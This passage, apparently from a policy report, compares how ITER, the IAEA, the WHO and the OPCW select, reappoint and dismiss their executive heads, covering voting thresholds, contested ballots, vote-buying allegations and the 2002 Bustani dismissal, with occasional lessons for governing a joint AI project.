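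Both readings can explain these defects, because the members' suppliers made the parts but the Agreement makes the Director-General responsible for ensuring their quality. Bigot's management also had critics. In the *Claessens Report* (2022), Michel Claessens, a former ITER spokesman, alleged serious mismanagement in the central organization and wrote that his discussions confirmed the French nuclear regulator's concerns. He is a committed opponent of the management, so his allegations need independent support.

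In 2024 ITER's leaders proposed a new baseline that moved the start of research to 2034. They attributed the revision to the pandemic and to the difficulty of making components for the first time, according to IFPiLM's *ITER Council presents updated project baseline* (2024). Sözcü puts the extra cost at about €5 billion and the total delay at about 18 years. Comparing the 2034 date with the earlier 2025 date is slightly unfair, because the machine due to start in 2034 is more complete than the one planned for 2025.

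The record better supports the structural reading. Three successive Directors-General missed their schedules while the members kept the same division of work. Motojima may still have been a poor choice, but replacing him could not give his successor command of the agencies, and the members were unwilling to give up their separate contracts.

A joint AI project could run into the same difficulty if its members contributed computing time from national data centres, as the states behind the European Future AI Initiative plan to do. A late contribution would probably do less damage than at ITER, since one data centre can often replace another, while nothing can replace a missing piece of a reactor vessel. Security would be harder, because the head would be responsible for model weights held on machines whose operators took orders from seven different governments.

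### The succession of 2022

Bigot died in May 2022, nearly three years before the end of his second term. The Agreement has no clause on an acting head, but Eisuke Tada, one of Bigot's deputies, ran the organization while the Council searched for a successor. In September the Council interviewed the finalists in Paris and unanimously chose Pietro Barabaschi, an Italian engineer (Nuclear Engineering International, 2022). He took office in October, five months after Bigot's death. Replacing Motojima had taken three times as long, even though the Council had far more warning.

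A death in office is easier to deal with in some ways. The members do not have to agree that anyone has failed, and no government has to give up on its own candidate. The members also have a stronger reason to hurry when only an interim head is in charge.

Barabaschi came from one of the agencies, Fusion for Energy, where he had become acting director in March 2015 after the previous director resigned. Bigot took over ITER the same month. In Fusion for Energy's *Pietro Barabaschi appointed Director-General of ITER Organization*, Barabaschi said that better integration of the central organization and the agencies would be a priority. Bigot had promised much the same seven years earlier, so his reforms had evidently left part of the problem unsolved.

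ITER Organization's *37th ITER Council Meeting* (2025) reported that in 2024 and 2025 the organization was somewhat ahead of schedule and had spent less than expected. Those results measure progress against the new baseline, which Barabaschi's management helped to write, not against the dates that earlier Directors-General had promised.

Even so, the project ran short of money in 2026, according to a letter from three European staff unions, Renouveau & Démocratie's *Staff reductions decided at the ITER Organization (IO) in July 2026* (2026). The unions write that several members were expected to contribute less cash. Barabaschi told staff to plan for a shortfall of about €170 million a year, or 20 per cent of annual income, and for the loss of 6 to 8 per cent of posts. The unions oppose the cuts, so their criticism is partisan, but they take these figures from Barabaschi's own message. He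 could dismiss staff and postpone work, but he could not make the members pay.

### The next selection

Barabaschi's five-year term runs to October 2027. The Council may extend it once, by up to five years. The unions report, at second hand, that he expected his successor to be appointed at the end of 2027 and would leave that person to decide whether to resume the postponed work. If so, the Council would need to extend his term briefly or appoint an acting head for the last weeks of the year.

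The Council's public statement after its June 2026 meeting, ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026), mentions neither a search nor an extension. Tada, who was interim head in 2022, chaired that meeting and may still be chair when the members choose a Director-General. The Council usually meets in June and November, so its last regular meeting before the term ends will probably be in June 2027. All seven members, including Russia and the United States, will have to agree on the same person.

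## The International Atomic Energy Agency: contested elections decided by a board

The IAEA promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons. A board of 35 member states chooses its Director General. Any twelve of them can block a candidate, whereas at ITER a single member can. Board members care a great deal about who leads the inspections, and some contests have been bitter. In 2009 the Board held twelve formal ballots over more than three months before one abstention decided the election.

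### Who votes, and how the Board counts

Under Article VII of the IAEA Statute, the Board of Governors appoints the Director General for four years with the approval of the General Conference, the annual meeting of all member states. The Conference elects 22 of the Board's 35 members by region for two-year terms. The outgoing Board designates the other 13 each year from the states most advanced in nuclear technology. In practice, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) always have seats.

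The two-thirds requirement comes from the Board's own rules, not the Statute. Under Rule 36 of the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, an appointment needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and Rule 38 counts abstaining governors as not voting. The Board could therefore lower the threshold without amending the Statute, although changing the rules also takes a two-thirds vote.

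Under this rule, a candidate needs at least twice as many yes votes as no votes. If all 35 governors vote, 24 to 11 is enough, but 23 to 12 is not. If a supporter abstains, the candidate loses one yes vote. An opponent's abstention has a larger effect because it reduces the number of yes votes needed by two.

The General Conference approves the Board's choice by a simple majority. American diplomats wrote in 2009 that a challenge there would be unprecedented, so in practice the Board's vote decides the appointment. At the World Health Organization, by contrast, the whole membership now chooses among candidates. The Statute places the Director General under the Board's "control", but Article VII has no clause on dismissal and no limit on the number of terms. Sigvard Eklund served for 20 years and his successor, Hans Blix, for 16. The reappointment vote every four years is therefore a dissatisfied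 government's most obvious chance to remove a Director General.

### Twelve ballots in 2009

Mohamed ElBaradei of Egypt was due to step down in November 2009 after twelve years as Director General. Japan nominated its ambassador in Vienna, Yukiya Amano, whom most industrialized countries supported. South Africa nominated Abdul Samad Minty, who drew most of his votes from developing countries. The Board voted in secret, but the results became public and are given below.

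| Date | Ballot | Result | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | First round | Amano 21, Minty 14 | 24 |
| 26 March | Second and third rounds | Amano 20, Minty 15 each time | 24 |
| 27 March | Choice of "leading candidate" | Amano 23, Minty 12 | Simple majority |
| 27 March | Amano, yes or no | 22 yes, 12 no, 1 abstention | 23 |
| 27 March | Minty, yes or no | 15 yes, 19 no, 1 abstention | 23 |
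| 2 July | First round | Amano 20, Minty 10, Echávarri 5 | 24 |
| 2 July | Three run-off rounds | Amano 23, Minty 12 each time | 24 |
| 2 July | Choice of "leading candidate" | Amano 23, Minty 12 | Simple majority |
| 2 July | Amano, yes or no | 23 yes, 11 no, 1 abstention | 23 |

The Board's procedure for that election allowed up to three rounds of voting between two candidates. If neither reached two-thirds, the Board picked a leading candidate by simple majority and then voted yes or no on that person alone. If that vote failed, it voted the same way on the other candidate.

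Amano gained about three votes overnight in March. US Mission UNVIE's *IAEA/DG* (2009), a leaked cable from the American mission to the UN organizations in Vienna, describes how Japan won them by lobbying 20 Board members between the two days of voting and asking Minty's supporters to abstain if they could not vote for Amano. Japan's prime minister telephoned Brazil's president to ask for an abstention, without success. Japan counted about 24 firm pledges but received at most 23 votes. Amano had already remarked that "some are lying", and the secret ballot made it easy for members to do so.

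In the yes-or-no vote on 27 March, one governor abstained, probably one who had previously voted for Amano. Amano's total fell from 23 to 22 while the opposition stayed at 12, so he was still short. If one of the twelve opponents had also abstained, a vote of 22 to 11 would have been exactly enough.

Neither candidate had a two-thirds majority, so the chair declared the list of candidates cleared and asked for new nominations. Both men stood again. UN News' *Japanese official chosen to head UN atomic watchdog* (2009) names three new candidates, all European: Luis Echávarri of Spain, Jean-Pol Poncelet of Belgium and Ernest Petrič of Slovenia. Poncelet and Petrič withdrew before the July vote, and Echávarri was eliminated in the first round.

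Echávarri's five votes then split three to two, which left Amano at 23 and Minty at 12, the same figures as in March. According to US Mission UNVIE's *IAEA/DG Race* (2009), Russia and Spain had switched to Minty only to stop Amano. In the last ballot one of Minty's supporters abstained, which cut the opposition to 11. Amano then needed at least 22 votes, and he had 23. The mission suspected that the abstention came from India, whose foreign minister was about to arrive in Tokyo. The mission's diplomats had campaigned for Amano and were guessing how countries voted in a secret ballot, but World Nuclear News' *Amano in the frame for IAEA leadership* (2009) confirms that the abstention decided the result.

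Reopening the field did not produce a compromise candidate. The second contest, three months later, produced a winner only because one of Minty's supporters abstained instead of voting no. If the rule had required two-thirds of all members, Amano would have needed 24 votes and lost again.

### The American campaign against ElBaradei

Four years earlier, the United States had tried to use the same rule to deny ElBaradei a third term. The George W. Bush administration had clashed with him over Iraq, where he reported no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme, and over Iran. ElBaradei said Iran had breached its obligations, but he let the member states decide whether to refer the matter to the Security Council. Officially, Washington objected only to the length of his tenure, citing a two-term policy that the largest donors to UN organizations had adopted in Geneva.

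The Washington Post article *IAEA Leader's Phone Tapped* (Linzer, 2004) reported that the Bush administration had intercepted dozens of ElBaradei's calls with Iranian diplomats and was searching the transcripts for material to use against him. Three officials who had read them said they contained no evidence of wrongdoing. The State Department also canvassed possible rivals, especially the Australian foreign minister, Alexander Downer, but none would stand. A Western diplomat quoted in *ElBaradei Unopposed for Third Term* (Pomper, 2005) called this a "chicken or egg problem", because candidates wouldn't come forward without support but couldn't get it until they did.

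Washington did not need a rival candidate to defeat ElBaradei. Twelve no votes, including its own, would have blocked him and reopened the field. But it could not persuade its allies to vote against a sitting head when they did not know who would replace him, and many suspected that it wanted revenge over Iraq. Governments that disliked the campaign but wanted to stay on good terms with Washington could not have helped it much by quietly abstaining, because ElBaradei could have won with 18 votes, barely half the Board, if nine members had abstained and eight had voted against him.

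The United States approached 15 countries, including Britain, Canada and Australia, and diplomats from all of them refused, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *ElBaradei to get Third Term*. European officials argued that the quarrel was helping Iran. After ElBaradei met Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice on 9 June 2005, the United States dropped its opposition, and four days later the Board reappointed him by consensus.

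American officials told reporters that they had set conditions, chiefly that ElBaradei be tougher on Iran. Lewis (2005), in *Washington Wavers on ElBaradei*, doubted that the conditions meant anything, because "tough" describes an attitude and not a policy, and because one of the officials had admitted that ElBaradei would "win either way". Lewis seems right about June, when Washington had already lost, but his argument is less reassuring about the preceding months. ElBaradei was then writing reports on Iran, and he knew that the United States, which paid about a quarter of the Agency's budget and was its largest funder, was looking for a reason to replace him. His reports show no obvious sign that he gave way. A director with fewer allies on the Board might have given way, and outsiders would have found it hard to detect.

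Pomper reported that, according to some diplomats, the uncertainty over ElBaradei's reappointment had also delayed the choice of a new head of inspections at the Agency.

The Agency's real contests have come when the post was vacant, and later reappointments were quiet. The Board gave Amano further terms by acclamation in 2013 and 2017, although he had promised in his 2009 campaign to serve only two terms. In 2023 it reappointed his successor the same way, with no other candidate, according to hirado.hu's *Rafael Grossi maradhat a NAÜ főigazgatója* (2023).

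### An acting head who wanted the job

Amano died in July 2019, more than two years before the end of his third term. Within days of the announcement of his death, the Board made Cornel Feruta, a Romanian diplomat on Amano's staff, acting head. In early August it set a deadline of 5 September for nominations and planned to decide in October. By late August Feruta was himself a candidate, running against Rafael Grossi, Argentina's ambassador in Vienna.

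An acting head who wants the permanent post is in an awkward position under the IAEA's rules. Whoever acts as Director General helps to organize the governing body's meetings, as at CERN, and also examines the credentials of the governors who will vote. These tasks are mostly clerical, and nothing suggests that Feruta misused them. The more serious problem is that the acting head also reports to the Board on nuclear inspections while asking the same governments for their votes.

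Feruta lost the election despite already being in office. The Board voted over two days at the end of October, and on the second day Grossi reportedly received 24 votes, enough for a two-thirds majority even if nobody abstained. World Nuclear News' *IAEA appoints its sixth director general* reports that the Board then appointed him by acclamation. The General Conference held a special session on 2 December to approve the choice, and Grossi took office the next day. By then the Agency had been without a permanent head for about four and a half months.

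A governing body can avoid the conflict by appointing an acting head who agrees not to stand. But the best deputy may then refuse the interim job, or the members may lose their best candidate. The Board's experience in 2019 suggests that the conflict is tolerable for a few months if the governing body sets the timetable early. It would be harder to tolerate in a long deadlock like the one in 2009, because an acting head who wants the permanent job could gain from delay.

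### Running for Secretary-General from the inspector's chair

In 2026 Grossi stood for election as UN Secretary-General while remaining head of the IAEA, where his second term runs until December 2027. To win, a candidate needs nine votes in the 15-member Security Council and no veto from a permanent member. He was therefore seeking the approval of governments with a direct interest in the findings of the inspections he oversaw.

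The Agency regularly inspects only some of the states whose support Grossi was seeking. Several of the Security Council's ten elected members accept regular inspections, and at least one of the ten, Panama, publicly promised him its support. The five permanent members are recognised nuclear-weapon states, and most of the Agency's inspections take place elsewhere. They care mostly about what the Director General reports about other countries. Russia occupies Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Grossi has visited repeatedly, and all five have strong views on Iran.

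The Statute has no rule against such a candidacy. Article VII includes the usual ban on outside instructions and requires the Director General to avoid any action that "might reflect on" his position, but that wording is too vague to settle the question. Rauf (2019), who had worked for both ElBaradei and Amano, distinguishes two sides of the job in *The IAEA*, written before Grossi's election. The Director General takes direction from the member states on policy, money and management, but must judge independently whether they have kept their nuclear obligations. Campaigning for their votes puts that independence at risk.

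Heads of the Agency have usually answered charges of bias by pointing to their reports. ElBaradei said that his were factual and that he had "no ax to grind", and Amano said much the same of his work on Iran. This is a partial defence, because inspectors' measurements leave limited room for invention. But a Director General also decides when to publish, which doubts to stress and when to travel to a capital, and readers cannot tell from the reports whether ambition affected those choices. Grossi also had a practical reason to stay, since resigning to campaign would have forced the Agency into another unplanned succession during wars in Iran and Ukraine.

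Neither Grossi nor any other candidate had won by early December 2026. The Council tests support in secret straw polls, where members "encourage" or "discourage" each candidate. Grossi's best result came in late October, when nine members encouraged him and four discouraged him, according to To Thema Online's *Κούρσα για την ηγεσία του ΟΗΕ*. In the tenth poll, on 30 November, seven encouraged him and eight discouraged him. Wagenheim (2026), in *UN secretary-general race still undecided after 10 straw polls*, reports that two permanent members supported him and three opposed him, and any one of those three could block him.

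Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led with eleven votes, but two permanent members opposed her. WSOC-TV's *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* reported on 4 December that the Council was still deadlocked and that diplomats were discussing a caretaker. Another candidate, Ivonne Baki, had proposed limiting the next Secretary-General to a single term.

The polls do not show which countries opposed Grossi, or whether his work at the IAEA was the reason. Every other candidate also faced opposition from at least one permanent member. If he loses, he will spend another year reporting on nuclear disputes involving governments that voted for or against him. A charter could require an executive head to step aside before campaigning for another post. For an inspectorate this is probably worth the disruption, but in a joint AI project the members would also have to trust an acting head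 with the model weights during the campaign.

### What governments trade for votes

A candidate who is one or two votes short on a board of 35 knows roughly which governments to approach, and those governments know how much their votes matter. Rauf describes reports of vote-swapping between organizations, promises of senior posts and loans from one government to another. He names no cases, though UN inspectors had recorded similar allegations in 2009 and recommended a ban on such favours. Rauf proposes holding the final rounds without a break so that nobody can make deals overnight. The American cables support him on the timing, since Japan gained its extra votes in March 2009 between one day's voting and the next. But delegates also use the break to ask their capitals for new instructions, and without it a compromise might be harder to reach.

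States also use threats in the bargaining. After Minty lost in March, South Africa's deputy head of mission warned American diplomats of "consequences" in other nuclear negotiations.

Twelve states were only 7 per cent of the Agency's 171 members in 2019, yet they could stop a candidate whom all the others wanted. Minty's supporters did so in March 2009. Industrialized countries can do the same, and they have more of the permanent seats. In 1991 the governor from the Philippines complained in the Board that every Director General so far had come from the United States or Sweden. Egypt, Japan and Argentina have since supplied one each, so the rule does not reserve the post for Western countries, but it makes winning very hard for any candidate whom the rich countries that pay most of the budget jointly oppose.

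Amano's election fits that pattern. Christian Science Monitor's *WikiLeaks cable portrays IAEA chief as 'in US court'* quotes another leaked cable, which described him as "solidly in the US court" on Iran. But the largest funder cannot get its way alone. It needs the support of eleven other governments, and no other government supported it in 2005 when it opposed ElBaradei's third term.

Each vote and abstention matters more on a smaller board. If the seven states and institutions behind a project like the European Future AI Initiative each had one vote under the IAEA's rule, five could appoint a head and three could block an appointment. If two members abstained, the requirement would fall to four votes, and a candidate could take office with the support of only four of the seven members.

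## The World Health Organization: from a board's single nominee to a vote of all members

The World Health Organization once chose its Director-General much as the IAEA does. Its Executive Board, made up of a few dozen member states, chose one nominee in private, and the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of all members, confirmed the choice. Since 2017, the Board has nominated up to three candidates, and every member state can vote on them. The change followed pressure from poorer regions for a better chance at the post, and a bitter re-election in 1993 that showed how vulnerable a small group of voters is to pressure.

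### One nominee, chosen in private

Under Article 31 of WHO's Constitution, the Assembly appoints the Director-General "on the nomination of the Board". The article does not limit the number of nominees, but for more than sixty years the Board put forward only one at a time. The Board, which had 31 members in the early 1990s and has 34 now, needed only a simple majority to choose its nominee, unlike the IAEA's Board. In January 1988 it nominated the Japanese physician Hiroshi Nakajima by 17 votes to 13, with one abstention, and the Assembly approved him in May.

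The Assembly could refuse the Board's nominee but could not choose someone else. It had never refused a nominee, and doing so would have sent the decision back to the Board. Most member states were not on the Board, so they had a say only after it had made its choice.

Nakajima sought a second five-year term in January 1993. Britain, the United States and most European countries supported Nakajima's former deputy, Mohammed Abdelmoumene of Algeria. According to India Environment Portal's *Gruelling days ahead at WHO for Nakajima*, the Board voted 18 to 13 for Nakajima, and a third candidate, Nigeria's health minister, received no votes. Nakajima would have lost if three of his supporters had switched to Abdelmoumene.

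On the day of the vote, The Independent reported rumours that money had changed hands and described intense pressure on poor countries to support Nakajima. India Environment Portal's *The battle is won, but who won the war?* cites a document accusing Japan of threatening to stop buying fish from the Maldives and coffee from Jamaica. Japan also allegedly told Algeria it would freeze a $250 million loan if Abdelmoumene stayed in the race.

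Sheridan's *World health chief faces fraud inquiry* reported that some Board members who voted for Nakajima had received lucrative WHO contracts, apparently in breach of normal procedures. The governments opposing him obtained an inquiry by WHO's external auditor, Sir John Bourn, who headed Britain's National Audit Office. Bourn's team found that WHO had awarded 65 contracts, mostly for temporary missions, in the six months before the vote, three times the number awarded in 1991. The team did not directly link the contracts to votes, but Sheridan's *United Nations* reported that the auditors criticized the procedures and management decisions behind the contracts.

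The audit therefore did not prove that Nakajima bought his re-election. That would have been hard to prove, because a well-paid mission can make a Board member grateful without anyone mentioning the vote. Even if nobody sold a vote, it was a serious defect that a head seeking another term could give work to the people who would decide on it.

Bourn finished his special report on 2 April 1993, but the Assembly still reappointed Nakajima when it met a month later. Governments that disliked him did not know whom the Board would nominate instead, a difficulty that also helped Mohamed ElBaradei keep his post at the IAEA in 2005. In January 1994, WHO presented the Board with provisional guidelines on contracts with Board members and their advisers (WHO 1994). About two years after the reappointment, Bourn refused to continue working with WHO because trust between his staff and its leadership had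 broken down, according to The Independent's *WHO chief survives, but for how long?*. The member states lost an auditor who had been willing to investigate Nakajima.

### Rotation or competition

WHO tightened its procedure later in the 1990s, but the Board still sent the Assembly only one nominee. *Resolutions of the World Health Organization on the Election of the Director-General* (2013), a legal commentary, lists the changes, including clear deadlines, an initial screening of candidates, compulsory secret ballots and a limit of two five-year terms.

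From 2006, WHO members disputed whether the post of Director-General should rotate among the organization's six regions. Every Director-General had come from the Americas, Europe or the Western Pacific. Some regional groups demanded rotation, and others firmly rejected it. People's Health Movement's *8.01 Election of the Director-General of the World Health Organization* records that a member state, acting on behalf of the African region, had the election procedure put on the Board's agenda.

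Rotating the post among regions would have guaranteed each one a turn, but with terms of five or ten years, a full cycle would have taken 30 to 60 years. It would also have excluded good candidates from five regions each time, and a region sure of its turn would have had less reason to nominate someone the others respected.

The members instead decided that the Board would nominate up to three people and the Assembly, where developing countries have most of the votes, would choose among them. They made this change without amending the Constitution, after a working group obtained a legal opinion on how several nominees would fit with Article 31. Resolution WHA65.15, which the Assembly adopted in 2012, calls for "due regard" to geographical balance but makes efficiency, competence and integrity paramount.

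In 2013, resolution WHA66.18 added a standard CV form for candidates, a forum where governments could question them, and a code of conduct for campaigns. WHO's staff found no suitable code at another international organization, so they drew on national electoral codes, a study by the Inter-Parliamentary Union, and the ethics codes of FIFA and the International Olympic Committee.

### How the vote works

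Under the procedure in WHO's *Process for the election of the Director-General*, a handbook for the 2022 election, governments send sealed proposals to the Board's chair. At the first screening, the Board can exclude a candidate only by consensus, for not meeting published criteria such as public health experience and competence in managing organizations. If more than five candidates remain, the Board cuts the list to five by secret ballot. It then interviews each candidate in public for up to an hour.

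The Board votes on the nominations in a private meeting. Each member picks three names, and a nominee needs a simple majority, which is 18 votes if all 34 members take part. A candidate whom most of the Assembly would prefer can therefore fail at this stage.

The Assembly also votes in secret, and the required majority falls if no candidate wins. The table uses the 194 members WHO had in 2017 and an example of 185 valid votes from *Election of the Director-General*, a presentation by WHO's Legal Counsel.

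| Ballot | Candidates | Majority required | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | Two-thirds of members present and voting | 124 |
| Second | 2 | Two-thirds of members present and voting | 124 |
| Third | 2 | More than half of all members | 98 |
| Fourth | 2 | More than half of members present and voting | 93 |

The candidate with the fewest votes drops out after the first ballot. One of the remaining two must win by the fourth ballot unless they tie, in which case the Assembly votes again. A third of the members can delay the result but cannot block it, whereas twelve governors blocked one at the IAEA in March 2009. The drawback is that a Director-General could take office with 93 votes, slightly less than half the membership.

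Eliminating the last-placed candidate can also remove the one most members would accept. Suppose the first ballot splits 75, 60 and 50. The third candidate is eliminated, even if everyone who voted for the other two ranks that person second. In that case, the third candidate would have beaten the leader by 110 votes to 75 in a direct contest.

### The first open contest

Six people stood in the first election under the new rules. WHO published their CVs and webcast a forum on 1 and 2 November 2016 where they spoke to member states (WHO 2016). The Board then nominated three of them: Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, a former Ethiopian health and foreign minister; David Nabarro, a British physician and UN official; and Sania Nishtar, a Pakistani cardiologist and former minister. In May 2017 the Assembly chose Tedros, who became the first Director-General from Africa. The African states had gained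 the post without rotation, though one election is not enough to show that the Board would have chosen differently under the old rules.

A vote of all members gives the winner a broader mandate. A head who needed a hundred or so votes depends less on any single supporter than one chosen by 18 governments, who has reason to favor each of them. Buying the result is also harder when there are more votes to buy and the ballot is secret. The public can also watch the candidates answer questions, which it couldn't do when the whole process took place inside the Board. A joint AI project could question candidates about management in public, but it would have to ask about the security of model weights in private.

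But campaigning to more than 190 governments is expensive. Nominations close about eight months before the vote, and WHO pays only for an economy-class ticket and a daily allowance when candidates attend its forums and interviews. Candidates and the governments backing them pay most of the other costs, which favours candidates from rich countries.

The code of conduct asks governments and candidates to disclose what they spend on campaigning and where the money comes from. A government that proposes a candidate should also disclose its grants and aid to other members during the campaign and the two years before it. This could expose some attempts to buy votes, but not a threat to stop importing a country's fish, which involves no grant to report. The rule on aid also does not cover governments that support a candidate but did not propose them. WHO's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) calls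 the code "a political understanding", so compliance depends mainly on fear of embarrassment.

Regional blocs can matter more in the Assembly than on the Board. The African Union had endorsed Tedros, but the ballot was secret, so nobody knows how many of its members voted for him. Secrecy also lets a small state vote against the wishes of its neighbours or a donor.

### The incumbent's unopposed re-election

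Tedros was the only candidate for the term that began in August 2022. Germany and other governments proposed him, but Ethiopia, which was at odds with him over the war in Tigray, did not. WHO lets any member propose a candidate of any nationality, so a director-general who has fallen out with their own government can still stand for re-election. At ITER, that government could veto an extension of the director's term.

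With a single candidate, WHO holds no forum and the candidate makes no statement to the Assembly before the vote. The Board still interviews the candidate, and both bodies still vote in secret. In the Assembly, a sole nominee needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and this threshold does not drop in later ballots. The rule formally makes an unopposed incumbent easier to block than the front-runner in a contest, but the doubt about a replacement that protected Nakajima also helps an unopposed incumbent.

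Tedros therefore faced less public questioning before his 2022 re-election than the newcomers had in 2016, even though he had a five-year record to ask about, including the response to Covid-19. WHO could fix this by holding the forum even when there is only one candidate. One unopposed re-election is weak evidence that incumbents deter rivals, but Rafael Grossi was also unopposed at the IAEA in 2023. CERN did better in 2019, when Fabiola Gianotti had to compete for her second term.

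### The choice due in 2027

Tedros cannot stand again, and his term ends on 15 August 2027. Six contenders were publicly known when nominations closed on 24 September 2026 (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *As WHO Nominations For Next Director-General Close, Six Contenders Emerge*). The official list of 29 October added a seventh, China's candidate. Qazinform's *WHO names candidates for director-general* (2026) gives the candidates' backgrounds.

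| Candidate | Proposed by | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Hanan Mohammed Al-Kuwari | Qatar | Former health minister and chair of WHO's Board |
| Hanan Balkhy | Saudi Arabia | WHO regional director, Eastern Mediterranean |
| Hans Kluge | Belgium | WHO regional director, Europe |
| María Neira | Spain | Led WHO's work on environment and climate |
| Budi Gunadi Sadikin | Indonesia | Health minister and former bank chief executive |
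| Li Song | China | Former head of women's and children's health at the National Health Commission |
| Gevorg Tamamyan | Botswana | Armenian children's cancer specialist |

WHO puts staff members who run for Director-General on special leave, including Balkhy and Kluge. Cullinan (2026), in *WHO Executive Board Adopts Process for Election of Next Director General*, reports that they receive half pay at first and full pay if the Board nominates them. WHO can put regional directors on leave more easily than the IAEA could put Grossi on leave, because a regional director's absence does not leave the whole organization without a head.

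The Board will meet from 25 January to 2 February 2027 to cut the seven candidates to five and then nominate up to three. KEI's *WHO Director-General elections* (2026), an overview by a non-profit group that works on access to medicines, lists China, Saudi Arabia and Spain among the Board's members. Three of the seven proposing governments can therefore vote for their own candidates. Cullinan notes that the Central African Republic, Mozambique and South Sudan, three of the Board's seven African members, are among the world's ten poorest countries. The reform moved the final decision to the Assembly, but the Board remains the obvious place to apply the kind of pressure alleged in 1993.

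Germany has become WHO's largest donor now that the United States has left, but this has not given it an easy path to the post. It wanted its contribution reflected in the choice and considered proposing Helge Braun, Angela Merkel's former chief of staff, but in the end proposed nobody. Health Policy Watch's *WHO Opens Nominations for Next Director General* cites a WHO source who said that Germany could not claim the top post while cutting its health funding.

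The candidates took questions from governments in Geneva on 18 and 19 November. Donors asked mostly about financial discipline, while African, Asian and Latin American delegations wanted to keep their health workers and produce more of their own medicines. UA.News' *Four WHO director-general candidates answer questions in Geneva* reports that none of the four who appeared on the first day named a programme to close, even though WHO is short of money. Kluge said that Africa could produce 15 to 20 essential medicines within six years, which is a year longer than the term he is seeking. Tamamyan promised to leave after one term if an independent assessment found that he had met less than 80 per cent of his goals. This promise is easier to check than most if someone other than Tamamyan sets the goals.

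On the forum's second day, Sadikin said he believed in promising little and delivering more. He then offered small island states a dedicated team, remote robotics and fast access to emergency bank money (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *As WHO Director-General Forum Closes, Contenders Pitch Banks, Science And Discipline*). Each of these states has as many votes as China. A public forum at least puts such promises on record, so members can hold the winner to them or notice when they conflict.

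Much of the 2027 procedure dates from revisions in 2020 that have never been used in a contested election, since Tedros had no opponent in 2022. WHO (2026) has scheduled a second forum for 15 March, when the remaining candidates are to debate with member states as a panel. The Assembly votes in May, and the new Director-General takes office on 16 August, after about three months to prepare, compared with the year Mark Thomson had at CERN.

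## The chemical weapons organization: the dismissal of José Bustani and the ruling against it

In April 2002 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) dismissed their Director-General, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, with three years of his term left. The United States led the campaign against him. In July 2003 the ILO Administrative Tribunal ruled that the dismissal was unlawful. The case shows what can happen when states remove an executive head under a treaty that does not say whether they may do so.

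The OPCW, based in The Hague, sends inspectors to check that countries are destroying their chemical weapons and not secretly making new ones. In the spring of 2002 it had 145 member states and a staff of about 500. Every member has a vote in its highest body, the Conference of the States Parties, which normally meets once a year. An Executive Council of 41 elected members supervises the Director-General between those meetings.

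### A treaty with no dismissal clause

Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Conference appoints the Director-General for four years on the Council's recommendation and may renew the appointment once. The article does not mention dismissal.

In March 2002 the OPCW's Legal Adviser concluded that the members could not remove Bustani before his term ended, because the term was fixed and other clauses protected the head's independence. Bustani circulated the opinion in *Note by the Director-General Forwarding the Legal Adviser's Opinion* (2002). The adviser added that the members could have declined to renew Bustani in 2000, and that his letter of appointment allowed him to resign early. The adviser worked under Bustani, which gave states that wanted to remove him a reason to doubt the advice.

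The United States and 24 co-sponsors relied on a different paragraph of Article VIII, which lets the Conference decide any matter within the scope of the Convention, including the powers and functions of the Technical Secretariat (the staff whom the Director-General leads). Their motion, in the OPCW's *Draft Decision Under Item Three of the Provisional Agenda* (2002), cites no other legal basis. Read this way, the Convention allows removal at will, although its drafters never said so.

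### From a private request to a public vote

The Conference first appointed Bustani in 1997. In May 2000, a year before his first term ended, it reappointed him by acclamation. According to Bustani, the United States initiated the renewal. The OPCW later told the Tribunal that some members already had doubts about his management at the time and accepted him only because there was no other candidate. Bustani replied that a year would have been long enough to find one.

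The campaign to remove Bustani lasted nearly three months, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002). In letters to foreign ministers, included in the OPCW's *Information Relevant to Item 3 of the Provisional Agenda* (2002), Bustani wrote that American diplomats asked Brazil to recall him in January 2002, and that Brazil answered that it had no say in his future. By his account, an American diplomat told two members of his office on 18 February that he should leave within 30 days if he wanted to avoid damage to his reputation, and ten days later the United States asked him directly to resign.

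Bustani argued that this request broke the Convention's ban on governments instructing or influencing the head. That seems too strict, because a member must be able to tell a head that it has lost confidence in him. His argument is stronger if the United States also threatened, as he said it did, to withhold its contribution, about 22 per cent of the budget, unless he left. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002), he put that year's American contribution at €12 million, half of it still unpaid, and asked the members whether €6 million was too high a price for the organization's independence.

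In March the United States asked the Executive Council to call on Bustani to resign by the end of the month. The motion failed, and on 22 March the United States requested a special session of the full Conference, which any member can obtain with the support of a third of the membership, or 49 states at the time. The session opened 30 days later.

### How one motion failed and the other passed

According to *Bustani v. Organisation For the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (Stanič 2004), the Council needs a two-thirds majority of all its members, whereas the Conference needs two-thirds of the members present and voting. The Conference can vote only after a 24-hour delay in which the chair tries to find a consensus.

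| Body | Yes | No | Abstained | Votes needed | Votes needed under the other body's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council, March 2002 (41 members) | 17 | 5 | 18 | 28 | 15 |
| Conference, 22 April 2002 (145 members) | 48 | 7 | 43 | 37 | 97 |

If each body had used the other's rule, both results would have been reversed. In the Council, 17 of the 22 yes and no votes (77 per cent) were in favour of the motion, but it fell 11 votes short because the 18 abstentions had the same effect as votes against it. In the Conference, 48 of the 55 yes and no votes (87 per cent) were in favour, but those 48 were only 49 per cent of the 98 votes and abstentions, and 33 per cent of the whole membership.

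On 2 April, Bustani warned foreign ministers that abstaining in the Conference would help the motion, and that governments which wanted him to stay would have to vote no. If 18 of the 43 abstaining states had voted no, the motion would have failed. Most of the abstaining states probably understood the voting rule and preferred not to offend either side.

The vote was also public. Under the OPCW's rules, any delegation can demand a roll call, in which each country answers aloud. The OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002) lists the seven countries that opposed the dismissal: Belarus, Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran, Mexico and Russia. France abstained, and the other 14 EU members at the time voted in favour.

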